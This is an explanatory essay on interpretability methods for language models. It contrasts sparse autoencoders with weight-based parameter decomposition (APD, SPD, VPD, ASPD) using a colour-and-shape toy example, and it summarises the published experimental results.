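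On a standard set of benchmarks, SAEs with the distilled core matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. The gains were clearest for absorption and for RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can be changed without disturbing others. The score for automated descriptions fell sharply when few latents were active.

The gradients help determine which latents are kept, but the training loss still comes from reconstructing one layer. If the SAE has learned only pairs, there are no separate attribute latents to select. If it has learned both, the pair latent can score higher than either attribute latent even when later layers use colour and shape separately. For example, if the gradient for a red square in the two-number code is (0.3, 0.2), the red and square latents score 0.3 and 0.2, but the red-square latent scores 0.5.

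The percentile may favour attributes because they are common rather than because of their role in the network. If it covers all sampled tokens, as the formula suggests, any latent active on fewer than 1% of them scores zero. That would keep common attributes and exclude rare pairs, including any that a later circuit uses.

### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq's proposal to start with the circuits leads to parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into parts instead of its activations. For one weight matrix *W*, the division can take the form

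*W* = Σ **u**_c**v**_cᵀ

Each component *c* reads the activation vector along **v**_c and writes the result along **u**_c. The components must sum to the weights, but the directions they read need not sum to the activation vector.

This removes the double counting. In the earlier example, three neurons read the two-number code along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. If each neuron gets its own component, the three components add up exactly to *W*. For a red square they give 1, 1 and 1.41, as the neurons do. A parameter decomposition can therefore have one component that reads "red" and another that reads "red square", as well as components for elephants and for size.

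A matrix has many such decompositions, so the method needs a way to choose one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which requires that a few components be enough to compute the output on any given input. The paper treats whether real networks' parameters divide this way as an empirical question. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), APD selects the components with the highest attributions on each batch of data. Every component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of computing resources.

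In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) described APD as impractical because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to training settings. Their replacement uses smaller components like those in the formula above and trains a second network to predict which ones matter on each input. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than APD and worked on slightly larger networks.

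The first parameter decomposition of a whole language model came from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives every component a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 on each token. It then multiplies the component by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength up to that. Training penalises any change in the network's output, both for random values of *r* and for values chosen to do as much damage as possible. Other penalties keep the importances low, discourage components that matter on many tokens, and keep the components' sum close to the original weights.

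The unimportant components must be removable in any combination. Otherwise, the method could learn a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the network's output on that text, and the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The requirement also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow versions, because when training switches the supposedly unimportant versions back on, their outputs add up to the wrong total.

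### Would it find colour and shape?

In the animal example, the VPD objective correctly favours one component per circuit if each input uses only a few circuits. A sentence about an elephant might need the elephant circuit and five attribute circuits, which takes six components. If each component read one attribute and wrote to every circuit that uses it, the same sentence would need all 50 components, because the elephant circuit depends on all the attributes. If every sentence needed all 50 attribute circuits, one component per circuit would take 51 components, and the objective would slightly favour the 50 attribute components.

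VPD's objective can still fail to separate colour from shape. Suppose a layer copies the two-number code, so that one neuron receives colour and another receives shape. An attribute decomposition has one component that copies colour and one that copies shape, and every picture needs both. Components that copy along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, add up to the same matrix. A red square lies on the first diagonal, so the second component receives zero input and can have any strength without affecting the output. Each picture needs only one diagonal component, so the objective should favour the diagonals.

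The first diagonal component is positive for red squares and negative for blue circles. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of something similar in practice, with some components taking part in two unrelated computations depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. They added the penalty on frequently needed components to discourage merged mechanisms, but it doesn't help here because the diagonals are also needed less often than the attributes.

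The diagonals lose their advantage if colour and shape vary independently in strength, because almost every picture then needs both components under either decomposition. Inputs that contain a colour without a shape would favour the attribute decomposition.

If the four attributes have directions at right angles, weight components have an advantage over SAE latents. An SAE latent can use a bias to respond only to red squares, but a weight component is linear, so the parallelogram constraint prevents it from giving 1 for the red square and 0 for the other three combinations.

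Even so, the objective doesn't quite favour separate colours and shapes. Three components could read red, blue and circle, and write "red plus square", "blue plus square" and "circle instead of square" respectively. A square then needs one component and a circle needs two, for an average of 1.5 per picture, compared with 2 when each colour and shape has its own component. These components read the right features, but their outputs make "square" the default shape. With 100 equally common colours and 100 equally common shapes, a similar division needs 1.99 components on average, which is almost the same as 2.

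### Tests on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and an average token needed 205.

They then repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components available. By a different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids ordinary feature splitting. But it doesn't rule out the diagonal components in the colour-shape example, because there are two of them, the same number as there are attribute components.

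The decomposition was less successful at preserving the model's behaviour. Scaling the unimportant components at random raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination of strengths for these components, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Some supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a great deal in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they are unsure how much is enough.

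VPD preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders with similar sparsity when each method used its standard training objective. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, although VPD was less specialised to its training objective. A language model rated the inputs that activated VPD components about as coherent as those for ordinary transcoder latents, once the experimenters excluded very low importances. It rated the VPD inputs more coherent than those for transcoders trained end to end.

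Unlike transcoders, VPD also decomposes attention layers. In one such layer, a component in the query weights responds to forms of "to be", and a component in the key weights responds to "it". Their interaction detects phrases such as "it is", so the decomposition doesn't need a separate component for the whole phrase. A similar interaction could link "red" to "square", though the paper doesn't test this.

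Analysts still have to work out how components combine. Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs between components, but they acknowledge that these graphs trace influences without giving the function that combines them.

VPD has proved difficult to scale up. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to a single weight matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model four inputs that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With VPD components, the success rate was 37% on GPT-2 Small, 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3 8B. With components from their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), it was 68%, 62% and 57%.

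Developers of a competing method ran this comparison, and VPD may need different settings for a single matrix in a large model. Cao and colleagues also tried excluding low importances, which had helped in the original study, but VPD still scored near chance on the two larger models.

ASPD links every weight component to one latent in a sparse dictionary of activations. The component is on when the latent is active and off otherwise. Training minimises two errors at once:

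loss = ‖*W***x** − Σ *g*_c(**v**_c · **x**)**u**_c‖² + λ‖**r** − **r̂**‖²

The first error measures how far the sum of the active components' outputs is from the matrix's true output. *g*_c is 1 if component *c* is active and 0 if it is not. The second measures how well the latents reconstruct **r**, a vector from the residual stream. The encoder limits how many latents are active, so the method needs no separate sparsity penalty.

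This makes training easier because the method can use the matrix's own output, without tracing effects through all the later layers. When Cao and colleagues added the first error term to VPD, its components became easier to interpret, but they were still much harder to interpret than ASPD's.

However, linking components to a sparse dictionary brings back the preference for pairs. If a "red square" latent switches on one component, that component can reproduce the matrix's whole output for red squares, even when the matrix processes colour and shape separately. Similarly, a component for elephants can produce all the effects of being an elephant, including those of being large. ASPD doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested these requirements and found mixed or negative effects on interpretability and the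 other measures.

The components are still useful for interventions. In Qwen3 8B, Cao and colleagues removed the components that most affected a chosen latent of a separately trained SAE. This changed that latent, relative to all the others, 6.7 times as much as removing random components did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9. These tests measure how well an edit isolates SAE latents, which may themselves represent attribute-object pairs.

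Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small together, using 442,368 components. In the eighth layer's MLP, they found a component that responds to names of particular broadcasters, such as NBC and Fox, and feeds strongly into another that responds to news in general. This resembles a circuit that reads an attribute from whole objects. To find a case like Bushnaq's, an analyst would also have to identify a circuit that reads "Fox" individually from the same activations and confirm by intervention that the model uses both.
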